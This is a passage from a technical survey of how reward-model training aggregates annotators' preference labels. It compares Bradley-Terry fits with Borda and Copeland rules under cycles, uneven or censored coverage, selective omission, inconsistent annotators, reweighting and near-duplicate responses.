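The weakness of this explanation is that the "majority" for each pair is a single person. Suppose a developer draws one of the forty annotators at random for each pair. B wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, and A wins both with probability 0.33. In just over a quarter of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. The method follows the labels, but it puts A, the annotators' actual Condorcet winner, first only a third of the time. A reward model that learns from single labels on many similar prompts will probably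 average them, which recovers the preference rates and therefore the Borda order.

Pareto optimality can also fail with single labels. If A is labelled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the fit gives all three the same score, although every available comparison of A with B favours A. Xiao and colleagues allow for cycles even within one person's labels. InstructGPT's annotators ranked whole slates, which rules out such cycles because a ranking can't contain one.

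### What uneven coverage does to the order

So far, all forty annotators have compared every pair. Now suppose that all forty still compare A with B and A with C, but fewer compare B with C. Of those who do, 90 percent still prefer B.

| Comparisons of B with C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (36 to 4) | 0 | 0.22 | −0.86 | B, A, C |
| 10 (9 to 1) | 0 | −0.10 | −0.51 | A, B, C |
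| None | 0 | −0.41 | −0.20 | A, C, B |

Each annotator's preferences are the same in every row, but the order is different in each. In the last row, the fit puts C above B even though 90 percent of annotators prefer B.

B ranks first because of its large win over C. The other comparisons suggest that C is slightly better than B, since A beats B with 60 percent of the votes but beats C with only 55 percent. No set of scores can match all three results, so the fit gives most weight to the pairs with the most comparisons. A and B tie when 16 annotators compare B with C. With fewer than 16, A comes first, and with fewer than three, B also falls behind C.

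With ten comparisons, the opponent-averaged win rate still puts B first at 0.65, followed by A at 0.575 and C at 0.275. The pooled win rate puts A first at 0.575, followed by B at 0.50 and C at 0.38, which is the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit. Without any comparisons of B with C, the opponent-averaged win rate is undefined for both.

The theorem also explains the middle row. The counts 40, 40 and 10 are what a developer would get by drawing A two thirds of the time and B and C one sixth each. Against that mix of opponents, the Borda scores are 0.525 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.40 for C, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them in the same order. This is still a Borda order, but it gives B's result against A four times the weight of its result against C. The theorem doesn't explain the last row, where B and C never meet, because any mix in which both can be drawn against A would sometimes pair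 them with each other.

In the earlier chain of four responses, by contrast, the fit recovered the right order from three of the six pairs because the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The forty annotators' preferences don't follow it exactly, so the choice of pairs affects the result. A Bradley-Terry fit to incomplete data therefore gives the order Borda scoring would give with full coverage only to the extent that the preferences follow the model.

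According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that a Bradley-Terry fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking, but their proof relied on comparing some pairs more often than others. The first row of the table shows that the fit can contradict the majorities even when all pairs are compared equally often, because it then follows Borda's rule.

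### When one function computes every score

The theorem also requires each response to have a free score. Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. A developer can build one by freezing a language model and training only its final layer. Ge and colleagues prove that even if every annotator ranks every response, the fit can place a response below one that every annotator likes less.

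The construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In the table's example, two thirds of the annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the other third give them weights of −1 and 0. Each annotator ranks the responses by the resulting scores.

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
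| A* | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B* | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C* | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Every annotator prefers C* to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts C higher. (The paper prints majority weights of 1 and 1, which would put C* below C. Weights of 1 and 3 produce the ranking that the proof needs.)

C* scores higher than C only if the second weight is more than twice the first. Both groups' weights meet this condition, but the fitted weights, about 0.42 and 0.09, do not. Most of the comparisons are between an A, a B and a C response, and two thirds of the annotators prefer them in that order. The best scores for these three types of response are almost evenly spaced. The first feature has values close to 2, 1 and 0 and can produce that spacing alone, so the second feature gets hardly any weight. The unanimous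 preference for C* over C has little influence on the fit because their features are so similar.

With free scores, C* would tie with B*, because their Borda scores are equal, and would stand well above C. The linear fit also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking, although a linear function could produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that switching to another loss doesn't help if that loss is convex and never falls as the error grows. This includes hinge loss, another common choice for training on comparisons.

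The failure is serious in principle, since every standard voting rule respects unanimous preferences. In this example, though, C and C* are near-copies, and a gap of 0.04 between their scores would usually have little effect on reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and don't measure how often trained reward models make such mistakes. Linear scoring is also a simplified case, as most developers train more than the final layer. However, Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer reward functions.

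Training on majority labels only partly fixes the problem. With linear scores, it reproduces a consistent majority ranking whenever a linear function can produce that ranking. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes violates Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority, so it may violate the unanimous one when linear scores can't satisfy both.

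The rule they propose instead is called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority.
2. Consider only the orders that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Among the responses that can come first in such an order, choose the one with the most majority wins.
4. Keep that response in first place, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

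In the six-response example, this rule returns the majority's whole ranking, with C* above C. It respects unanimous preferences and reproduces a consistent majority ranking when linear scores can produce it. If more than half the annotators share a first choice, that response comes first, and moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose. Linear programs can test which responses can take each place in the ranking, and the number of programs grows quadratically with the number of responses.

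Ge and colleagues note that their rule doesn't need complete rankings, only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences. A developer could estimate both from a sample, but this is difficult when judgements are sparse. With one label per pair, every observed preference looks unanimous. If those labels form a cycle, no order can respect them all, so the rule can't produce a ranking.

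Xiao and colleagues reply that developers don't need a new rule, because Bradley-Terry training on majority labels already satisfies the same axioms. This is simpler, but their proof assumes each response's score can be set independently, while the failures Ge and colleagues identify come from linear scores. Their result therefore applies to reward models flexible enough to fit the majority's choice on every pair. A large network may come close to this on its training data, but its scores for new responses depend on what it learned from other responses, so neither proof guarantees that it will respect a unanimous preference.

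### How small a departure can reverse the order

When coverage is equal and scores are free, maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry fitting and Borda scoring produce the same order, even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. With other ways of estimating the strengths, agreement with Borda can depend on the model holding. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, use a spectral method that ranks items by how much time a random walk from losers to winners spends on each. This method recovers the true strengths and agrees with Borda scoring if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

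Makur and Singh prove that the two orders can differ when the preferences depart from the model by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. Their measure of departure stays within a constant factor of the root-mean-square difference between the actual preference rates and the closest Bradley-Terry rates. The proof constructs preferences in which almost every pair is even:

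- Item 1 loses to each item in the second half of the field with probability 0.58.
- Item 2 almost always loses to a group that makes up 8 percent of the field, and is even with everyone else.

Item 2 has 0.01 more expected wins than item 1, so Borda scoring ranks it higher. But the random walk ranks item 1 higher, because it weights wins over strong items more than wins over weak ones. The items that almost always beat item 2 score slightly higher than the rest, so losing to them lowers item 2's score more. With 100 items, the root-mean-square difference between these preferences and Bradley-Terry rates is only about two percentage points.

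A departure this small is also hard to detect. Makur and Singh show that with k comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure a test can reliably detect is on the order of 1/√(nk). For a fixed k, this shrinks as n grows at the same rate as the departure that reverses the order. A dataset may therefore pass a test of the Bradley-Terry model even though the two methods rank some items differently. However, the two reversed items are nearly tied, and a lead of 0.01 expected wins in a field of 100 would make little difference to a reward model.

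Missing comparisons make the maximum-likelihood fit fragile too. Suppose 51 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 51 percent prefer C to A, and 53 percent prefer B to C. With full coverage, B wins 51 percent of its comparisons on average, A 50 percent and C 49 percent, so both Borda scoring and the Bradley-Terry fit rank them B, A, C. If nobody compares B with C, the fit ranks them C, A, B, the reverse order. These preference rates are within two percentage points of rates that a Bradley-Terry model could produce. Moving all three proportionally closer to 50 percent makes the departure from the model arbitrarily small, but the order still reverses. So when a pair has no comparisons, even a very small departure doesn't guarantee that the fit will match the full-coverage order.

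## How the reason for a missing entry biases the result

A response may be unranked because the annotator never saw it or because they saw it and rejected it, and the reason can change which response wins.

Ten annotators rank the responses A, B and C. Six put A above B and leave C out. The other four rank C first, A second and B third. If the six never saw C, everyone who judged C put it first. If they saw C and left it out as the worst of the three, most annotators put it last.

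| Treatment of the six gaps | A | B | C | Assumption about the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero points for C | 16 | 6 | 8 | They saw C and rejected it |
| Average over possible completions | 14 | 2 | 14 | They never saw C, and it could stand anywhere |
| Pooled win rate over observed pairs | 10/14 | 0/14 | 8/8 | They never saw C |

If the six annotators rejected C, giving it zero points is correct. Sharing the leftover points gives the same totals, because the only empty place is worth nothing. If the six never saw C, giving it zero points counts their lack of an opinion as six last places. Ignoring the gaps treats a rejection as no opinion, so it discards twelve preferences against C if the six did reject it.

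Averaging over completions produces a tie between A and C because it ignores what the six annotators who didn't judge C thought of it. If they had agreed with the four who did, C would have 20 points, A 10 and B none. C would still beat A, by 14 points to 13, if three of the six had put C first and three had put it last.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same problem. In the observed pairs, A beats B ten times, and C beats A and B four times each. C never loses, so the fit has no finite solution. A ridge penalty of any size makes the scores finite and puts C first. If the developer adds the twelve comparisons implied by rejection, the scores are finite without a penalty and A comes first, with scores of 1.24 for A, 0 for C and −0.31 for B.

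### When positions go missing

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) models how the gaps arise. It assumes that each annotator has a complete ranking in mind and that the dataset keeps only part of it, a loss the paper calls *coarsening*. Coarsening is *rank-dependent* if the choice of which positions to keep, which may be random, doesn't depend on which responses occupy them, as when the dataset records everyone's top three. Showing each annotator a random subset of the responses is different, because it removes particular responses whatever their positions.

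Rank-dependent gaps are missing not at random, because a response's absence depends on where the annotator ranked it, but the process treats all responses alike. That was not true of the ten annotators if the six rejected C. In that case, everyone who put C last stopped after two places and everyone who put it first continued to the third, so where annotators stopped depended on how they ranked the responses.

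In the earlier rank-breaking example, with Plackett-Luce strengths of 14, 5 and 1, one selection kept only the comparison between first and second place. Coarsening has the same effect if it keeps only the top two places.

| Pair | True rate at which the first beats the second | Rate in the recorded comparisons | Share of annotators who supply this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.737 | 0.714 | 81.7% |
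| A and C | 0.933 | 0.760 | 15.4% |
| B and C | 0.833 | 0.559 | 3.0% |

C looks much better than it is because it appears in the data only when an annotator ranks it in the top two. Most of its losses come from third-place rankings, which the data omits.

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues remark that the recorded rates no longer agree with a Plackett-Luce model. They don't agree with the original strengths, but a Bradley-Terry model with other strengths fits them exactly. Write T for the total of all strengths. The chance that i comes first and j second is g(i)/T · g(j)/(T − g(i)). Dividing this by the chance of the reverse order gives

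odds of i over j = (T − g(j))/(T − g(i)).

The recorded data therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model in which each response i has strength 1/(T − g(i)). In the example, these strengths are in the ratio 3.17 to 1.27 to 1, instead of 14 to 5 to 1. The new strength always increases with the old one, so the responses stay in the same order. The gaps between their scores are far too small, but a goodness-of-fit test would not detect this.

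The compression gets worse with larger slates. If one response out of ten is twice as strong as each of the others, the odds in its favour fall from 2:1 to 10:9. Detecting the difference between it and one of the others would then take about 45 times as many recorded comparisons of that pair.

### Why the majorities survive

With Plackett-Luce rankings, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that rank-dependent coarsening never reverses a majority, whichever pairs of positions survive. The proof matches each ranking with its mirror image:

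1. Take two responses, i and j, with i the stronger. For every ranking that puts i above j, form another by exchanging the two and leaving everything else in place.
2. In both rankings the two responses occupy the same pair of positions, so the dataset is equally likely to record them.
3. The Plackett-Luce model makes the ranking with i above j more probable, because placing the stronger response early removes more of the competition for the places that follow.
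4. Adding up all the matched rankings shows that i wins more of the recorded comparisons than j.

With enough data, the observed majority is therefore right for every pair. The Copeland rule uses only these majorities, so it recovers the true order. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove the same for *feedback arc set*, a method that chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded comparisons.

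They had no such proof for Bradley-Terry or for Borda scoring, which they define as the opponent-averaged win rate. Both methods use the sizes of the win rates as well as their direction, and coarsening distorts the sizes by different amounts for different pairs. The calculation above shows that when only the top two places survive, a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly and both methods give the right order. It does not cover mixtures of several position pairs.

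The proof for majorities also fails without an assumption about how people rank. In the paper's counterexample, 80 percent of people rank A, B, C, 10 percent rank B, C, A, and 10 percent rank C, B, A. The data include only each person's second and third places, so the 80 percent who rank A first contribute only comparisons between B and C. A appears only when someone ranks it last, so it loses every recorded comparison and every method puts it at the bottom.

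A milder version of this example occurs with the forty annotators used earlier to compare Borda with majority voting. A beats C by 22 to 18 in their complete rankings, but would lose to C by 14 to 2 if the data kept only their second and third places. In both examples, a sizeable group puts the overall favourite last, which is plausible when annotators have different values.

### Simulations and sushi

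The 2017 paper tests twelve aggregation methods and several variants on simulated rankings of three, four, five and seven items. Each simulated person contributes one comparison between the items in a fixed pair of positions, and the results are averages over 500 runs.

When Plackett-Luce generated the rankings, most methods came close to the true order. Bradley-Terry did slightly better than the others and feedback arc set did visibly worse, even though feedback arc set had a proof of consistency and Bradley-Terry did not. Such a proof applies to unlimited data, so it need not predict which method does best with limited data. Accuracy was lowest when the recorded positions were adjacent and improved as they moved further apart.

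The order of the methods changed under the Mallows model, which multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−β) for each pair it orders differently from a central ranking. A larger β means more agreement. Bradley-Terry became visibly less accurate, and Copeland did much better than every other method. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues suggest this is because the Mallows model depends only on order and has no strengths for a score-based method to estimate.

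They also used the sushi rankings from the rank-breaking studies, again keeping one comparison per person. Fixed positions gave worse results than randomly chosen ones, although both supplied the same number of comparisons, so the loss came from the bias. The methods differed little. There is no true order of sushi, so they compared each method's result with the ranking that method produced from all the pairs. This measures how much coarsening changes a method's answer, but it can't show which method's answer is better.

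### When the gaps come from the design

Gaps are much less harmful if the developer chooses each annotator's slate in advance. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) studies this case with a *selective Mallows model*, in which each annotator ranks a given subset of the items according to a Mallows model on that subset. The annotators' preferences don't affect which items are missing.

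The important quantity is p, the share of slates that contain a pair, taken for the pair that appears together least often. The researchers estimate the order by counting, for each item, how many others beat it in at least half of the rankings that contain both. This is the Copeland rule with random tie-breaking. For n items and a tolerated failure probability ε, it finds the complete central ranking with a number of rankings on the order of

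log(n/ε)/(p · (1 − e^(−β))²).

The proof only requires a bound on the error for each pair. Two neighbouring items in a slate are ranked in the wrong order with probability 1/(1 + e^β), and items further apart less often. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that more than half the comparisons of a pair are wrong, and summing over all pairs bounds the chance of any mistake. With 20 items and β = 2, 29 comparisons of every pair are enough for 95 percent confidence by this bound. If the rarest pair appears in a tenth of the slates, that means 290 rankings.

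Fotakis and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about log(n/ε)/(pβ) rankings in the worst case. This bound depends on n, p and ε in the same way as the first formula, but it depends on β differently when annotators agree only weakly. Larger slates reduce the number of annotators needed, because each ranking covers more pairs, but they don't reduce the number of comparisons needed per pair. In simulations with 20 items and β = 2, the number of rankings needed for 95 percent success was roughly proportional to 1/p, as the theory predicts.

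Finding only the best k items in order can take far fewer rankings, provided k isn't too small. The upper bound becomes

log(k/ε)/(p · (1 − e^(−β))²) + log(n/ε)/(p²βk),

up to constant factors. The first term covers sorting the leading items, and the second covers separating them from the rest.

The model's assumption that only the items on a slate matter is doubtful for judgements of responses. It implies that an annotator who sees just the best and the worst response is as likely to reverse them as to reverse two neighbours. With β = 2, that probability is 12 percent. Adding a response of intermediate quality to the slate reduces the probability of reversing the best and the worst to 3 percent. Real annotators would probably find it easy to tell a very good response from a very bad one without a third for reference.

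### Learning the top places from censored rankings

The selective Mallows model doesn't apply when annotators decide what to leave out. *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti et al., 2026) addresses gaps that depend on position, as the 2017 paper did, but with weaker assumptions. It introduces *positional censoring*, in which each observation keeps the comparisons between some pairs of positions and drops the rest. The set of pairs may vary from one annotator to the next, as long as it doesn't depend on the annotator's ranking.

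They assume that every ranking has some chance of occurring, and that rankings satisfy *strict complete consensus*, which means there is a true order such that, in any ranking, swapping two items that stand in the right order makes the ranking less probable. Step 3 of the proof about majorities uses this property. Plackett-Luce models with unequal strengths and Mallows models that count reversed pairs both have it, but neither model is required.

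The forty annotators violate this condition. Fourteen rank B, C, A and none rank A, C, B, which counts against A being better than B. But twenty rank A, B, C and only two rank B, A, C, which counts against B being better than A. Migali and colleagues prove that if either of their assumptions fails, two different true orders can produce the same observations, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them.

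Their algorithm, PIRATE, works as follows:

1. For each pair, calculate the share of the recorded comparisons that each item won, and a margin of √(ln(3Tn/δ)/N). Here T is the number of rankings collected, n the number of items, N the number of comparisons of that pair, and δ the tolerated probability of error.
2. Draw an arrow from i to j if i's win rate minus the margin is higher than j's win rate plus the margin.
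3. Follow the arrows. A path from i to j places i above j even if their direct comparisons are too few to decide.
4. Stop when the arrows determine the best k items and their order. Otherwise, collect another ranking.

The result is correct with probability above 1 − δ. The expected number of rankings depends on the quantity

c(i, j) = f(i, j) · d(i, j)²,

where f is the share of rankings that record the pair and d is the difference between the two items' recorded win rates. The algorithm needs at most (128/c) · ln(96n/(cδ)) rankings on average, with c taken from the hardest pair that it has to decide. Migali and colleagues also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

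If A, B and C have strengths of 14, 5 and 1 and only the top two places are kept, c is 0.15 for A and B, 0.042 for A and C, and 0.0004 for B and C. Identifying A as the best response requires only the pairs that involve A. Finding the full order also requires comparing B with C, which takes about a hundred times as many rankings. For 95 percent confidence, the upper bounds are about 36,500 rankings for the best response and 5.1 million for the full order.

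The constants in these bounds are loose, but a prompt in a reward-model dataset often has only three to five annotators. So the guarantee is more relevant to ranking a few language models from a very large number of votes than to ranking the responses to one prompt.

Some disagreement between annotators can help. If only the top two places are kept and everyone ranks A, B, C, the data contain no comparison of B with C. Annotators who occasionally put C in the top two supply the missing comparison. Migali and colleagues show that, with three items and Mallows rankings, their bound on the number of rankings is lowest at a moderate level of noise.

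The paper also shows that the pooled win rate can badly misrank items under positional censoring. In its example, A, B, C and D have Plackett-Luce strengths of 50, 49, 0.99 and 0.01, and the data record only first place against second and third place against fourth. A and B usually take the top two places and split the wins about equally, while C usually comes third and beats D, so A's pooled win rate is 0.51 and C's is 0.97. A beats C by two to one in the few rankings that compare them, so Copeland, the opponent-averaged win rate and a Bradley-Terry fit all rank A above C.

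Bradley-Terry failed in another of the paper's tests, which used 15 items. The simulated annotators followed a Plackett-Luce model, and the data included only the order of each annotator's top three and bottom three items. This imitates people who give opinions only about what they strongly like or dislike. In runs of up to ten million rankings, PIRATE found the true order, while the Bradley-Terry fit, the pooled win rate and a spectral method did not. When random pairs were missing instead, all four methods performed about equally well.

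This is evidence against the 2017 paper's suggestion that Bradley-Terry probably recovers the right order under any rank-dependent coarsening. It is less clear that PIRATE is needed. For the simulations, the researchers removed its margin of error and drew an arrow whenever an item won more than half the comparisons. With enough data, this gives the same order as Copeland. The 2017 proof already covers Copeland, but the experiment did not include it.

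PIRATE's advantage was also small on real data. It did slightly better than the other methods on censored sushi rankings and about the same on ratings of the 25 most-rated films in the MovieLens dataset.

### When omission depends on the response

Annotators may also leave out a response for reasons other than its position, such as its length, offensive content or unfamiliar subject. In an extreme example from Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues, the data include one item only when it comes last. That item then looks like the worst whatever people think of it, and nothing in the data can correct this.

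Less extreme omission can be just as hard to detect. Suppose that annotators who prefer response i in a comparison submit their judgement with probability r(i), and otherwise skip it. If their preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the observed odds are

odds of i over j = g(i) · r(i)/(g(j) · r(j)).

These odds also follow a Bradley-Terry model, but with log r(i) added to each response's score, so the model fits the recorded comparisons perfectly and still gives the wrong scores. For example, if 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, but half of those who prefer A skip the comparison while everyone who prefers B submits it, A wins only 43 percent of the recorded comparisons. More data collected this way would make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

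This could happen with optional comparisons inside a product. If people who like short answers are less willing to fill in a feedback form, the reward model will learn that users prefer long answers.

### Limited attention

Missing entries and careless answers can have the same cause. An annotator who can't see a difference between two responses may skip the comparison, call it a tie or guess, depending partly on the interface. Evidence about guesses is therefore relevant to missing entries, although it doesn't measure them.

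In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Xing models the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the annotator would find after careful thought, β is the attention given to the comparison, and η covers influences such as presentation order and format. This β is unrelated to the one in the Mallows model. Votes can split evenly because the responses are about equally good (Δ near zero) or because one is much better but the difference is hard to notice (β near zero). A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Choices alone can't distinguish them, because many combinations of η, β and Δ produce the same choice rates.

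Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when every majority is right. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. At one strength of the effect, 60 percent of annotators choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C, because they notice the difference between B and C most easily. With equal coverage, Bradley-Terry gives the Borda order, which puts B first because of its large win over C. That win is large only because C's flaw is easier to see next to B.

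Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models that are now old, such as Claude 2.1. Xing dropped the 31 percent that were ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any cycle of models would sum to zero, apart from chance. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in data simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008).

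The departure from a single score per model is therefore real but small, and limited attention may not be its cause, because combining votes from different people on different prompts can also produce cycles. The result on the same pairs also weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side instead of dropping it.

Direct evidence of unequal sensitivity comes from a different kind of task. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 participants chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each step of difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the participant, a sixfold range. If nothing else influenced the choice, the least sensitive participant would be right 61 percent of the time at a difference of one step, and the most sensitive 94 percent.

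Response times in this task contained information that the choices did not. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But participants could easily see the angles, whereas an annotator may miss the important flaw in a long answer and might then answer quickly. Response times may therefore not reveal hidden differences between responses as well as they reveal small differences in angle.

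### Answers without a preference

Some annotators answer without having a view. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, and the idea goes back to a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data contain non-attitudes too. They cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the distribution of answers substantially. An interface that requires a choice may therefore produce complete data because annotators without a view guess instead of leaving a gap.

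The researchers examined two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. PRISM records people's ratings of language models' responses, and PluriHarms records how harmful people consider various prompts. One annotator rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of such pairs. That is much higher than the overall rate, so a minority of more consistent annotators must have supplied most of the pairs. The similarity threshold was also looser in PluriHarms, where some differences were justified because one prompt was more harmful.

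In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases (57 percent) as non-attitudes, such as one annotator's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" on different occasions. They classified another 14 as preferences formed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

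The 57 percent figure for non-attitudes covers only cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, not PRISM as a whole. It also depends on their judgement of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

In PluriHarms, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

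These inconsistencies don't simply average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

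Removing these annotators also creates gaps that are not random. If inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, discarding their ratings makes the group look stricter than it is. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether their lower ratings were noise or a real difference in views. The researchers did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by selecting annotators by those traits.

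None of these studies shows how often annotators of reward-model data leave out a response they have seen, or whether they mostly leave out the ones they dislike. PRISM and PluriHarms contain the ratings people gave, and the Chatbot Arena data contain the votes they cast. A developer who treats the submission rates r(i) as equal for all responses is making an assumption that these studies don't test.

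## Corrections for uneven and selective coverage

To correct for missing judgements, a developer must know or assume something about why they are missing. The mildest assumption is that the recorded judgements on each pair are a random sample of all annotators' judgements on that pair. Each pair's recorded win rate is then right on average, and only the number of comparisons varies between pairs.

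### Weighting by inverse coverage

Let a(i, j) be the probability that an annotator's judgement of responses i and j reaches the dataset. Inverse-coverage weighting multiplies each recorded comparison by 1/a(i, j):

loss = −Σ [W(i, j)/a(i, j)] · log P(i beats j),

where the sum runs over both orders of every pair. If a(i, j) is unknown, the number of comparisons N(i, j) can replace it, which gives every pair the same total weight. With free scores, the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their opponent-averaged win rates.

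When only ten of the forty annotators compared B with C, the unweighted fit ranked the responses A, B, C instead of B, A, C. Coverage of this pair is one quarter, so each comparison of B with C gets a weight of 4. B's nine wins over C become 36 and its one loss becomes 4, the same counts as with full coverage. The scores return to 0.22 for B, 0 for A and −0.86 for C.

Weighting doesn't help if nobody compares B with C, because there are no wins or losses to weight. The fit then relies on their results against A, which imply that 45 percent of annotators prefer B to C, when 90 percent do.

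Weighting also increases the variance. A weight of w multiplies the variance from each comparison by w², and there are only 1/w as many comparisons, so the pair contributes w times as much variance as it would with full coverage. In this example, if different annotators drawn from a large population judge each pair, the standard error of B's 0.075 lead over A in opponent-averaged win rate rises only from 0.090 to 0.099. If B and C were compared only once, the weight would be 40, and that annotator's choice would determine whether B or C ranked first.

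A developer can limit this drawback by capping the weights. A and B tie when B and C have the equivalent of 16 comparisons, so any weight above 1.6 puts B first. A cap of 2 would correct the order here, although the scores would keep some of the bias.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a different method to give every pair equal weight. It estimates each pair's preference rate, converts the rates to log-odds and fits scores to them by least squares. A response's score is then its average log-odds against all the responses, including a zero for itself. For the forty annotators, the scores are 0.60 for B, 0.20 for A and −0.80 for C. The method still requires an estimated rate for every pair, and without smoothing, a pair's log-odds are infinite if one response has won every comparison.

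Weights can also correct for differences between annotators if the dataset records them. Suppose 50 people compare A and B on phones and 50 do so on computers. A is preferred by 80 percent of the phone users and 40 percent of the computer users, so it should win 60 percent of comparisons overall. But only 10 phone users submit their judgements, compared with 40 computer users, so A wins 24 of the 50 recorded comparisons, or 48 percent. Weighting each phone judgement by 5 and each computer judgement by 1.25 restores the 60 percent.

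Recommender systems use the same correction under the name inverse propensity weighting. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) explains that a user who never interacted with an item may never have seen it. Researchers often don't know the probability that a user saw an item, so they estimate it with a separate model or guess it from the item's popularity. The correction is only as accurate as that estimate. It also fails if people who prefer A skip more often than people who prefer B within groups that look the same in the records, because the recorded win rates are then wrong in every group.

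### Near-duplicate responses

Equal coverage of every pair can still give one answer too much influence. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce a few kinds of answer to a prompt, so the same answer may appear in several paraphrases. Borda scoring and the Bradley-Terry fit treat each paraphrase as a separate opponent, so a response that does well against that answer gets credit for each paraphrase.

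*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle. Response A beats B with 64 percent of the votes, B beats C with 64 percent, and C beats A with 55 percent. The table shows each response's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie, before and after the developer adds an exact copy of C.

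| Response | Three responses | With a copy of C | With a copy of C, sharing C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.530 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.500 |
| C and its copy | 0.470 | 0.478 | 0.470 |

Adding a copy of C moves B from second place to first, although no annotator's preferences have changed. In an unpenalised Bradley-Terry fit, A goes from leading B by 0.12 to trailing it by 0.10. Counting C and its copy as half an opponent each restores the original result.

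Procaccia and colleagues define *robustness to approximate clones* for data in which every observed preference rate equals the population's rate. Choose any tolerance δ above zero. A method is robust if there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

- the new response and its neighbour get scores within δ of each other;
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ.

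The usual Bradley-Terry fit with a ridge penalty provably violates this condition. Merging exact copies before training solves the problem only for exact copies.

Their estimator gives response i a weight v(i), with the weights summing to one, and minimises

−Σ v(i) · v(j) · q(i, j) · log P(i beats j) + (λ/2) · Σ v(i) · s(i)²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. To find the weights, the developer represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight v(i) is the share of the space that lies closer to response i than to any other response. A near-copy mostly takes its share from its neighbour, so the other weights hardly change.

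The resulting order follows the weighted average win rate, Σ v(j) · q(i, j). This is the Borda theorem with the weights v(j) in place of the probabilities of drawing each opponent. The penalty is proportional to v(i), as the theorem requires.

The weights can shift a lot between near-copies. In the paper's example, three responses are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) gives the new response a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of the one at (1, 1) to 0.025. If annotators have judged the new response only a few times, the estimate for both depends on those few judgements. The proof of robustness avoids this problem by assuming that every pair has been compared many times.

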